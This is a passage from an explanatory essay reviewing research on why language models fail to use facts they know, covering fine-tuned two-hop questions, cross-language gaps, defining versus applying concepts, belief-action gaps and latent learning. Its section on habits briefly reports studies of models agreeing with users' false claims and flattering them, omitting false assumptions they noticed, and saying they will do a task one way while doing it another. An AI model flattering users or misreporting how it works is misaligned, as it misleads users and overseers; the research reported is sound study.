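Ordinary training puts little pressure on the model to correct this. Once the model gives the right answer to the direct question a probability of 0.99, the loss is only 0.01, and the weight updates become too small to change much. In some runs, the usable form of the fact gradually spread to the layers used to answer the chained question, and the model began to answer it. In other runs, the spread stopped before reaching those layers.

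The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that makes a middle layer's representation of "embryo" more like a later layer's. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled for two small Qwen models and rose by about a fifth for two small Llama models, with no loss in recall.

### A word to say and an entity to use

Shi agrees that the problem lies in how fine-tuning stores a fact, but explains it differently. In Shi's experiments, only the first fact is new, as with Lena Hart's citizenship. The second, such as who Japan's head of state is, comes from pretraining.

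After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time, and they already knew 86 to 91 percent of the second facts before fine-tuning. If the errors were independent, the models should have answered 83 to 91 percent of the two-hop questions correctly (0.97 × 0.86 to 1.00 × 0.91). They answered about 30 percent correctly. On the original versions of the same chains, they answered 51 to 54 percent correctly using only what they had learned in pretraining.

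The shortfall is roughly 35 percentage points even when both facts come from pretraining, and fine-tuning the first fact adds about 20 more. The comparison is approximate because the original chains go through different countries and people and so use different second facts.

To find the cause of the second shortfall, Shi looked at the internal state at the end of phrases such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The layers that do the second hop take the bridge entity from that state. In an unedited Qwen2.5-7B, this begins in the middle layers and ends at about layer 24 of 28, so an entity inserted in the late layers arrives too late to affect the answer.

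After fine-tuning, the state at this point should represent Japan. Shi compared it with the original model's state when reading "This is about Japan", using the squared distance between the two states divided by the squared length of the original model's state. A value of 0 means the states are identical. At layer 24, the typical distance to the new entity was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 afterward, so training had not brought the state any closer. In most questions, it was still closer to the old entity.

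In a patching experiment, Shi replaced only the state at the end of the phrase with the original model's representation of the new entity. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28 percent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 54 percent. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The model could therefore use the new entity in the second hop, but fine-tuning had not supplied it.

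Shi distinguishes a word to say from an entity to read. Fine-tuning makes "Japan" the likely next word after a question about Lena Hart's citizenship, but it doesn't make the phrase "Lena Hart's country" produce the same internal state as the word "Japan" does in a prompt.

### Writing facts in a form other layers can use

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains for this match directly. Let *h* be the state at the end of the phrase in the model that is being trained, and *e* the original model's state at the word "Japan" in "This is about Japan", both at the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge entity. LEGIBLE adds this term to the usual loss:

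*L*ʳᵉᵃᵈ = ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

Training now reduces this distance, which is the same one used in the earlier comparison. A second term keeps the same phrase unchanged for a few other people, so that the model doesn't start treating them as Japanese too. The training text contains no two-hop questions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 213 two-hop questions in which the first fact was new. The last column gives the unedited model's score on the original chains.

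| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LEGIBLE | Original facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 71 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 62 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 63 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 78 | 61 |

The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in a short response to either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule, Qwen2.5-7B's scores were lower but in the same order: 50 percent with LEGIBLE, 35 percent on the original facts and 15 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. LEGIBLE also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17 to 49 percent on Balesni and colleagues' questions with one invented fact. The model got only 67 percent of these right when the question named the real entity directly, so there was little room for further improvement.

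Two comparisons support Shi's explanation. The first is with CaKE, which trains the model on practice questions that another language model writes about each new fact. Models trained this way scored only 27 to 34 percent, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The practice should have helped if the problem were that the models had not learned to reason with new facts.

For the second comparison, Shi changed only LEGIBLE's target *e*. When the target was the direction that makes the model output the word "Japan", accuracy was 22 to 23 percent, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method works only if the target contains the model's own representation of Japan as something it has read about, so changing the right layer is not enough.

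This may also explain why Dai and colleagues' training method scored only 11 to 25 percent in Shi's tests. The method makes a middle layer resemble a later one, and the later layer may hold the fact mainly as a word to output. But the two papers tested different kinds of questions, and Dai and colleagues used smaller models and chains in which both facts were new, so their method could be useful in one setting and harmful in the other.

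AlphaEdit scored 46 to 53 percent on the 213 questions, much better than ordinary fine-tuning, even though it was not designed for two-hop questions. But when the edited fact was the second hop, so that the question described its subject without naming it, AlphaEdit answered only 2 to 12 percent correctly. AlphaEdit derives its key from the subject's name, which never appears in these questions. So a new fact must both supply an entity that the next step can use and be retrievable from an entity that earlier layers have worked out.

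LEGIBLE still has side effects. After LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B could recall only 66 percent of the facts it had previously recalled about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

### How much of the fault is in storage

Like Dai and colleagues, Shi blames the way fine-tuning writes a fact into the model, but Shi goes further and calls the model's reasoning "intact". That seems too strong, given that the unedited models combined only about half of the facts they had learned in pretraining. Shi argues that many of these older facts are also stored mainly as words to say. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5-7B on facts it already knew. On new questions for which the model knew both single facts, accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 percent.

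This is good evidence that storage also accounts for part of the first shortfall, though it may not account for all of it. DeepSeek V3 sometimes had both numbers available and still did not add them, which looks more like a failure of reasoning than of storage.

A lack of full inference, which a defender of the integrated-agent argument could again cite, does not explain why Qwen2.5-7B named Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. It would be a fair explanation if the model had merely failed to make an inference about Japan's head of state. In the gelato case, the model did make an inference, but from the old fact that training had replaced. It could use the new fact to answer a direct question but not for the second hop, so it did not have general access to that fact.

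But this barrier differs from the one around a module, because the layers that do the second hop can use the new country once it reaches them in the right form. Whether it does depends on how the model learned that fact, so the same model can combine some of its facts easily but not others.

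## Facts stated in one context and ignored in another

A model has to combine two facts to name Lena Hart's new head of state. But models can also fail when they don't need to combine facts. A model can state a fact in one context and ignore it in another where it applies just as much, because the question is in a different language or because the model has to act on the fact instead of stating it.

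A model may state a fact in one context and ignore it in another for at least three reasons. The fact may be unavailable in the second context, in which case only supplying it again would help. It may be available but uncued, in which case a hint should bring it out. Or another tendency from training may override it, even though the model has access to it. An unavailable fact is the most direct evidence against general access. An overridden fact is more like the fear of flying, which persists even while a passenger is thinking about how safe planes are.

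### The same question in another language

It is well known in Germany that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt. German Wikipedia has an article about Meister, but many other Wikipedias don't. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) collected Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and built 384 questions from them. Human annotators checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. A model has probably read about Meister mostly in German, so if it can also answer a question about him in Korean, the fact has most likely carried over from German.

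GPT-4o carried 67 percent of the facts it got right in the original language over to other languages, and Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 65 percent. A shared script made this much easier. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over every fact from German to Indonesian, which both use the Latin alphabet, but only 23.5 percent from Portuguese to Japanese.

To find out what was missing, Goldman and colleagues gave the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash more and more help. The table shows the percentage of facts the model carried over.

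| What the prompt added to the question | Carried over |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4 |
| The name of the original language | 70.0 |
| The title of the original article | 75.8 |
| The passage containing the answer | 96.0 |

Giving the model the name of a language closed about a fifth of the gap. Since that name can't reveal the answer, some of these facts were available and only lacked a cue. The title is a less clean hint because it can also be the answer, as "Tobias Meister" would be for the question about Brad Pitt's voice. The last row shows that once the fact was in the context, the model had little trouble reading it in one language and answering in another.

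Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, think that most of these facts are available in every language but that the answers are noisier in some. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers in Hindi that the organization Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992, but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew. The model's Hebrew guesses cluster around 1992, whereas they should fall almost anywhere if the fact were unavailable in Hebrew.

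In their model, every possible answer has a score, and the scores *z* are the same in both languages except for a multiplier α, which is smaller in the second language:

*p*(original) = softmax(α₁*z*), *p*(other) = softmax(α₂*z*), with α₂ < α₁

Softmax converts scores into probabilities, as in the toy model of the reversal curse. Suppose that in Hindi the right year leads each of 50 other years by 8 points. Its probability is then 1/(1 + 50*e*⁻⁸), or 98 percent. If the multiplier is half as large in Hebrew, the lead shrinks to 4 points and the probability to 1/(1 + 50*e*⁻⁴), or 52 percent. The model would get the Hebrew question wrong almost half the time, although each wrong year would have a probability of less than 1 percent.

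If this is right, averaging over several answers should bring the answers in the two languages closer together. Piratla and colleagues took ten responses to each question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions, the average responses in the original language and in the others were about as close in meaning as two correct answers worded differently. This measure is coarse and may count 1988 as close to 1992. But on questions whose answer is a year, they found that the more consistently a model answered in the original language, the more often its most common answer was the same in the other language. They don't know why answers are noisier in the other language.

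Some of these failures seem to arise at the end of the model's computation. According to *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), LLaMA 2 retrieves a fact in layers that represent it similarly across languages, and converts it into the language of the question only from about layer 28. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that fails at this conversion. When asked a question in Spanish, it ranks "London" highly in its late layers but does not produce "Londres".

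Names in the question also cause difficulty. When Piratla and colleagues translated everything except the names, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the lost accuracy. A similar hint helped much less in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026). Starting the model's written reasoning with the key name in its original script raised accuracy on cross-script questions by only 2.1 percentage points. Models that reason at length may already work out many of the names.

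Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. They now carry ways of reasoning from one language to another almost completely, but not isolated facts. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and estimated what fraction of its accuracy in the original language each model keeps in the others. The typical fraction rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on a set of math problems, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on multiple-choice questions that mix knowledge and reasoning. The paper found no such improvement on ECLeKTic. A change of script also made a clear difference only on ECLeKTic, where the average fraction was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different ones.

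Models can still recall many of the missing facts when they approach the question differently. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 38.4 to 50.6 percent when the model explored each question in many languages before answering. This could be because one of the languages cued the fact, or because many attempts averaged out the noise. Either way, the weights contained more facts than the model gave when asked once. These experiments give no evidence that a competing tendency overrides the answer.

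### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o can correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it was asked to write in one, it produced lines that didn't rhyme, and when asked about them, it correctly answered that they didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this pattern after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could apply concepts they could define. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got about 28 percent of the yes-or-no decisions wrong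 (guessing would get half wrong) and failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked for an example or an edit.

Mancoridis and colleagues report the first of these figures as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that this makes the failures look bigger. The objection is fair for the yes-or-no decisions, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the paper had not doubled.

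The post's objection to the theory is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and will also define it wrongly. So, they argue, a person who defines a concept correctly can be trusted to use it, but a model can't. The post replies that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. The paper has no human comparison group, so it gives no evidence that people would do better on these tasks. It does show that the gap between defining and using a concept isn't due to relying on definitions alone, because models that also had to classify several examples correctly did only modestly better on later questions.

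It is also unclear which fact the models failed to use. The definition of ABAB doesn't state which words rhyme, and a poet has to plan the end of a line before writing the beginning, so a model could have full access to the definition and still lack the skill to apply it. The psychology examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Deciding whether a post shows a particular bias is partly a matter of judgment.

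In a second test, which depends less on skill, the model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31 percent. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, the figure was 2 percent or less, so language models need not contradict themselves this often. But a model can evidently apply a concept consistently and still get it wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was no better overall at using the concepts than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without that training. It did better on the yes-or-no decisions and worse on the edits.

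These results don't show whether the model couldn't access its definition or could have but wasn't cued to, because the researchers don't report a condition in which that definition was in the model's context while it did the task.

### A correct calculation and a different choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, effectively created that condition with a simple gambling game. They gave Google's open model Gemma 2 27B a row of colored buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. To do well, the player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the best one found so far.

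A standard algorithm for this, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a value and presses the one with the highest. In a common version, the value of button *a* is

*U*(*a*) = average reward of *a* + *c*√(ln *t* / *n*ₐ)

where *t* is the number of presses so far, *n*ₐ is how many of them were on *a*, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. That term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for a button nobody has pressed, so the algorithm tries everything once before it settles down.

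The researchers had the model write out this algorithm, calculate the values and then choose. In 87 percent of cases, it correctly calculated which button to press. After these correct calculations, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. It made what Schmied and colleagues call the greedy choice 58 percent of the time (their introduction gives 64), pressing the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. This differs from the right choice only if the right button is untried, so in these cases the model had worked out that it should try a new button but didn't.

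The model had just written the fact down and had been instructed to act on it. Either a tendency to stick with familiar buttons overrode the calculation, or the model made mistakes in carrying the result over to its final line. The first explanation fits better, because random mistakes would not favor familiar buttons so strongly. The same model also played almost as well as the algorithm when every button had been pressed once at the start, so it could compare known buttons and mainly avoided unknown ones.

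If the cause is a tendency, training should be able to change it. Schmied and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Both then played better, and the smallest tried more buttons. An extra reward for pressing new buttons raised the share it tried from 50 to 70 percent. These results fit the explanation, but they had measured the gap between calculation and choice in the largest model, which they did not train.

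A more recent experiment looks inside the model. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They trained probes to read from its internal states where it was and whether it had the key, and estimated from its moves how much it valued each square. If *g*(*a*) is the value of the square that move *a* leads to, the belief–action gap is

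*R* = max E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)]

The maximum is over all possible moves *a*′, *a* is the move the model made, and E is the average over the places where, according to the probes, the model might be. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move given its own beliefs about where it is. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned in writing first.

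These numbers depend on estimated values, which were poor. With four moves to choose from, the estimates predicted the model's move 29 percent of the time before reasoning and 45 percent after, so part of the gap may be error in the estimates. Three of the failures are easier to interpret, because the model correctly reported in a separate query that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

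Okcu and colleagues also tried to control the moves directly. When they copied part of the written reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the copied text. Changing internal states had much less effect, even where probes could easily read information from them. They conclude that some failures come from how the model uses information it has, but that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

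### Habits that a model says are wrong

Someone may recheck a stove she has just checked, even while admitting that rechecking makes no sense. The closest parallel in a language model would be flattery that the model itself labels as wrong. Most chat models will describe empty praise as bad for the user, and many still give it. But there seems to be no controlled study in which a model labels flattery as wrong, identifies its own reply as flattery, and then continues to flatter.

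The closest experiments study when models agree with users. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement only if the model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked a neutral question. This rules out simple ignorance, but it doesn't show whether the user's claim overrides the correct answer or keeps the model from retrieving it.

Written reasoning can show that the model has retrieved the fact. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice false assumptions in requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven reasoning models (about 21 percent), the reasoning identified the false assumption but the final answer did not mention it. As in the gambling game, the model had the fact in its context when it produced the answer. Either a reluctance to contradict the user or a habit of keeping answers short would explain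 the omission.

Training that isn't about facts can change how often a model agrees with users. In one experiment, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a model express or suppress one of 20 randomly chosen values. A neutrally trained version agreed inappropriately in 37.9 percent of cases. Models trained to emphasize self-expression agreed inappropriately more often than models trained to suppress it, while the effect was reversed for intellectual objectivity and clinical precision. Because rewarding a value doesn't teach a model which of a user's claims are false, how often it goes along with them seems to depend partly on a tendency that training can change separately from its knowledge.

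Models also say they will do a task one way and then do it another way. In an example from *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a model says that it will read each file manually, then passes them all to a tool that checks them in one batch. The paper calls this a gap between commitment and action rather than between belief and action. The promise may only have been a likely reply to the instruction the model was given. Similarly, a model that condemns flattery may only be agreeing with a user who seems to dislike it.

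Even if a model clearly condemned flattery and still flattered users, this would not quite refute the integrated-agent argument, because a tendency to flatter need not rest on a mistake. *The Compliance Gap* cites research that traces sycophancy to human raters, who rewarded agreeable answers during training. A model trained this way could know that a poem is bad and that praise won't help the poet, and still tend to praise it.

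A better test would start with a habit that does depend on a fact. Researchers could train a model to warn people about a certain ladder because its locking hinge fails, then teach it that the manufacturer has replaced the hinge. If the model still gave the warning even though it could state that the ladder is now safe and explain that the warning no longer makes sense, its behavior would be much closer to a recalcitrant fear.

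### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether nine models' decisions could be predicted from their stated opinions. The predictions were very good for the best models, which suggests that those models don't usually ignore in one task what they concluded in another.

They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads a description of a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether one group's average result will be higher than the other's.

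Each model answered 16 separate questions about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, with the answer given as a number, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions under stated conditions, using four probability thresholds, each worded three ways. For a threshold of 20 percent, the first wording describes a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20 percent. The second wording is an instruction to screen if the probability is at least 20 percent. The third states that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A consistent decision-maker who cares only about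 the average outcome would treat all three alike.

Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j*,

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model's answer is yes, and logit(*z*) is ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), which converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. The parameter βⱼ measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. The model's actual threshold is the value of *z* at which logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, where yes and no are equally likely.

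Suppose that βⱼ is 3 and αⱼ is 4.16, which puts the threshold at 20 percent. The model would then say yes about 83 percent of the time if its degree of belief were 30 percent, and about 8 percent of the time if it were 10 percent. When the model states a probability as a number, the answer is instead drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters *z*φ and (1 − *z*)φ, which has mean *z* and gets narrower as φ increases.

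The formula is quite restrictive because it requires that a stronger belief always make "yes" more likely and that the 16 answers be independent of one another once *z* is fixed. If a model's decisions followed something other than its stated probabilities, a single number could not predict both. The researchers estimated the parameters on some cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the probability answers.

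For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made almost no difference. For the best models, the method also worked well on a wording or subject not used in the estimation, and the answer to one simple question about the probability was over 90 percent as informative as all the other answers combined.

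The wording of a decision affected weaker models more. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision worded differently. Such differences were largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined for this effect, and its thresholds were close to those in the instructions.

This is strong evidence that the gambling game and the failed rhymes don't reflect a general split between what models conclude and what they do. Those experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises with capability. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the language gap, which has persisted in much newer models.

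The model received the whole case with every question, so it could have produced this result simply by assessing the patient afresh 16 times and reaching about the same conclusion each time. Smolin and Wilder claim only that the models behave as if they had a degree of belief. They also found that this apparent belief depends partly on the text the model has just written. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

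The prompt always included the case, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can use a fact stored in its weights across different tasks. The model did draw on general knowledge from its weights, such as that kidney disease becomes more common with age, but pretraining has repeated that knowledge in thousands of contexts. The prompts also stated the costs and payoffs and asked for reasoning before every answer, so the model didn't have to recall anything without a cue or act against a habit. All 16 questions asked for an estimate or a decision, and none asked the model to criticize an assumption. Being asked to do that led another model to reject a false law of gravity it had been using.

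Researchers could use the same method to test stored facts by fine-tuning a model on the profiles of invented patients, then asking the 16 questions with only a patient's name in the prompt. Judging by Lena Hart, the model might recite a patient's blood pressure correctly but ignore it when deciding about screening.

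## The same facts in the prompt and in the weights, and why written reasoning helps

In several of the experiments so far, a model that failed to use a fact stored in its weights succeeded once the fact was in its context. To measure how much this matters, researchers have to compare how well one model uses the same facts when they are trained into its weights and when they are given in its context.

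Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025) fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents. They put the same documents, or a random eighth of them if the set was large, in the prompt of another copy. They then checked whether each copy gave the right answer a higher probability than several wrong ones.

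On the invented celebrities, the copy with the documents in its prompt almost always chose the right name for a description, although the documents gave the name first. The fine-tuned copy almost never did, scoring well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Its training text also described some other celebrities in both orders, name first and description first, so it had learned to produce those people's names and favored them regardless of the description. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this preference as well as a failure to connect the description to the right name.

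In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) reduced this bias by also training a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to produce names from the whole list without any description. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed, even with 16 attempts per question, and the model did best with the documents in its prompt.

The gap was smaller for other kinds of fact. On comparisons between nonsense words, the model still did better with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make it harder to reason over a long prompt. The fine-tuned model also did better than chance on syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Associating the words is sometimes enough to reach the valid conclusion, but it fails for most forms of syllogism,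 so the model did much better with the statements in its prompt.

Their most realistic test used 110 categories of animals and objects with real properties but invented names. The model might read in one article that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals), and in another that abmes are rony (warm-blooded). Having the articles in the prompt helped with reversals and syllogisms, but hardly at all when they gave only a category's parent category and the model had to infer everything else about it.

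Fine-tuning alone also produced some correct reversals in this test. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can also use the wings to connect eagles to birds. A fact with many related facts may therefore spread further than an isolated sentence about Daphne Barrington. If so, the celebrity experiment is a poor guide to the way well-known facts spread.

Much of the advantage of having a fact in the prompt comes from how a transformer processes text. When the prompt contains a sentence about Barrington's film, both her name and the film have internal states that attention can draw on. Given a question about the film, the model can find the film in that sentence and then her name, and given a question about her, it can go from her name to the film. The weights contain no such sentence, and training has mainly changed what the model computes after reading her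 name.

### Longer chains in the prompt

Putting facts in the prompt makes each one easier to use, but a model can still fail to combine facts it has just read. Detkov and colleagues turned off written reasoning and gave three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, questions that required chains of one to six real facts. In one version, the model had to answer from memory, and the questions used only facts it knew. In the other, the prompt gave the facts under invented names, along with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations.

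With two facts, all three models answered every question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but 37 to 64 percent correctly from memory. With four facts, they answered at most 12 percent correctly from memory. Accuracy from the prompt also fell as the chains got longer. Kimi answered 99 percent of the three-fact questions correctly, 81 percent with four facts, 58 percent with five and 29 percent with six. DeepSeek did no better than chance with five facts.

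The models did better when the prompt gave the facts with their real names, which let them use both the prompt and their memory. With six facts, they answered correctly 36 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 29 percent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone. Real names may let a model use what it remembers when it loses track of the chain.

In a harder test, models often failed at just two steps. The prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the models had to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. They could name a direct neighbor at least 99 percent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Each step in the chains of real facts led to a single entity, whereas each point in the network had about three neighbors, and the model also had to exclude points it could reach in one step. All the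 facts were in the prompt, so the failure must have come from the amount of work the model had to do with them before answering.

### Latent learning

In experiments from the 1920s to the 1940s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes containing food and water, which they ignored. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats ran to the food or water they needed. Psychologists call this latent learning. An animal picks up information that is irrelevant to its present task and uses it later for another.

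In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that language models mostly lack the ability to learn information from a text that the training task doesn't require. They give the reversal curse, failed two-hop questions and facts that don't carry over to another language as examples. They describe a training example as a text *x*, a task *t* and the right output *f*(*x*, *t*). Training on this example teaches the model to produce *f*(*x*, *t*), but doesn't directly train it to store what it would need for a different task *t*′ on the same text, even if it could do *t*′ with the text in its prompt.

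Suppose that a model's only source on the matter is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". The table shows what they predict.

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The model has both abilities that the bottom-right case requires, since it can recall the sentence and can reverse a sentence that it reads. To test the prediction, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 20,000 invented facts and on the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. The models saw 19,800 examples of reversal and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right. Some of Kim and colleagues' small transformers did fill gaps of this kind, so the failure isn't inevitable.

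A test with codebooks gave the same result without any reversal. Each codebook assigned codes to 40 symbols. For some codebooks, the training text included certain codes in the definition but never used them in an encoded message. The models could recite the full definition, and they could encode those symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but they almost always failed without it. The fact had the same direction and wording each time, so the models lacked practice in using it for encoding.

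The rats may have relied on episodic memory, the memory of particular past experiences. In mammals, this depends on a brain region called the hippocampus, and damage to it impairs some but not all kinds of latent learning. A model could have something similar if a program found relevant documents from its training and put them back into its context, which would turn the hard case in the table into an easy one.

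Lampinen and colleagues tested this by adding a relevant training document to the prompt, usually with several irrelevant ones. The models then did very well on the missing reversals and the unused codes. Retrieval also helped agents in simulated mazes reach objects they had often passed but that had never been their targets, although they still failed more often than they did with familiar targets.

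The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, but a real system would have to find it. The models also had to learn how to use retrieved text. When the training documents never contained a fact together with its reverse, retrieval raised accuracy on the missing reversals to only about 12 percent.

### What changes when the model writes a step down

Written reasoning lets a model put a fact into its context without a search program. If a model has to say immediately who is head of state of Lena Hart's country, its middle layers tend to represent her old country, as in Shi's experiments, and it names the wrong person.

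If the model writes out its reasoning first, it begins with a phrase such as "Lena Hart is a citizen of", which fine-tuning taught it to complete with "Japan". It can then complete "The head of state of Japan is", as it learned to do in pretraining. Writing splits the question into two single recalls. It also puts "Japan", which the model could otherwise only output, into the context, where every layer can use it.

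*DiscoLoop*, by Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), shows that the second effect matters separately. They trained a small looped transformer, which ran the same layers twice, on facts about two sets of 500 invented entities. The practice questions, which required combining facts, covered only the first set. The model answered 71.1 percent of new two-hop questions correctly for the first set and 8.3 percent for the second.

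The order of the layers could not explain this, because the second round had access to everything in the first. Nor had the model failed to find the bridge entity, which had a probability of almost 1 after the first round in both sets. But the state that carried it into the second round was quite unlike the vector with which the same word normally enters the model. For the second set, the cosine between them was only 0.27. Fu and colleagues therefore changed that state *h* between the rounds, without further training:

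*h* ← (1 − α)*h* + α*w*

Here *w* is the rescaled input vector of the word to which the model gave the highest probability. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent, and with α at about 0.5 it was close to 100 percent on both sets. Writing the word down goes further, because the word's vector then enters the bottom layer with nothing else mixed in.

Looping alone can be enough when the unpracticed facts are less isolated. It was enough in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the unpracticed facts concerned entities that also appeared in the practice questions, and in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), where only 5 percent of the facts were missing from the practice questions. All three experiments used small models and artificial facts, so they only indirectly support this account of written reasoning in large models.

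*Why think step by step?* (2023) attributes the benefit of written reasoning to the training data rather than to the model's layers. A training document usually covers a few closely related things. Many documents connect France with Paris, and others describe the climate of Paris, but fewer may connect France directly with an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has learned well instead of one it has hardly seen.

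Errors still accumulate when a model writes out its reasoning. If it recalls each fact correctly 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of four facts will be right about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Actual results can be much worse, as they were for the Qwen model that Dai and colleagues tested on biomedical facts. A model also has to work out which facts to write down, and a direct question about each fact doesn't test that.

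Written reasoning resembles correcting a belief on reflection more than having the fact generally available. The model usually answers the question about the head of state correctly once "Japan" appears next to it, but until then the new fact may have no effect. A defender of the integrated-agent argument might reply that the reasoner is the whole system, including what it writes. The argument would then depend on how reliably the system writes down the relevant facts.

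### Recalling a single fact

Models often fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the location of the band Oasis's first gig, the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to just before the answer, then had it continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

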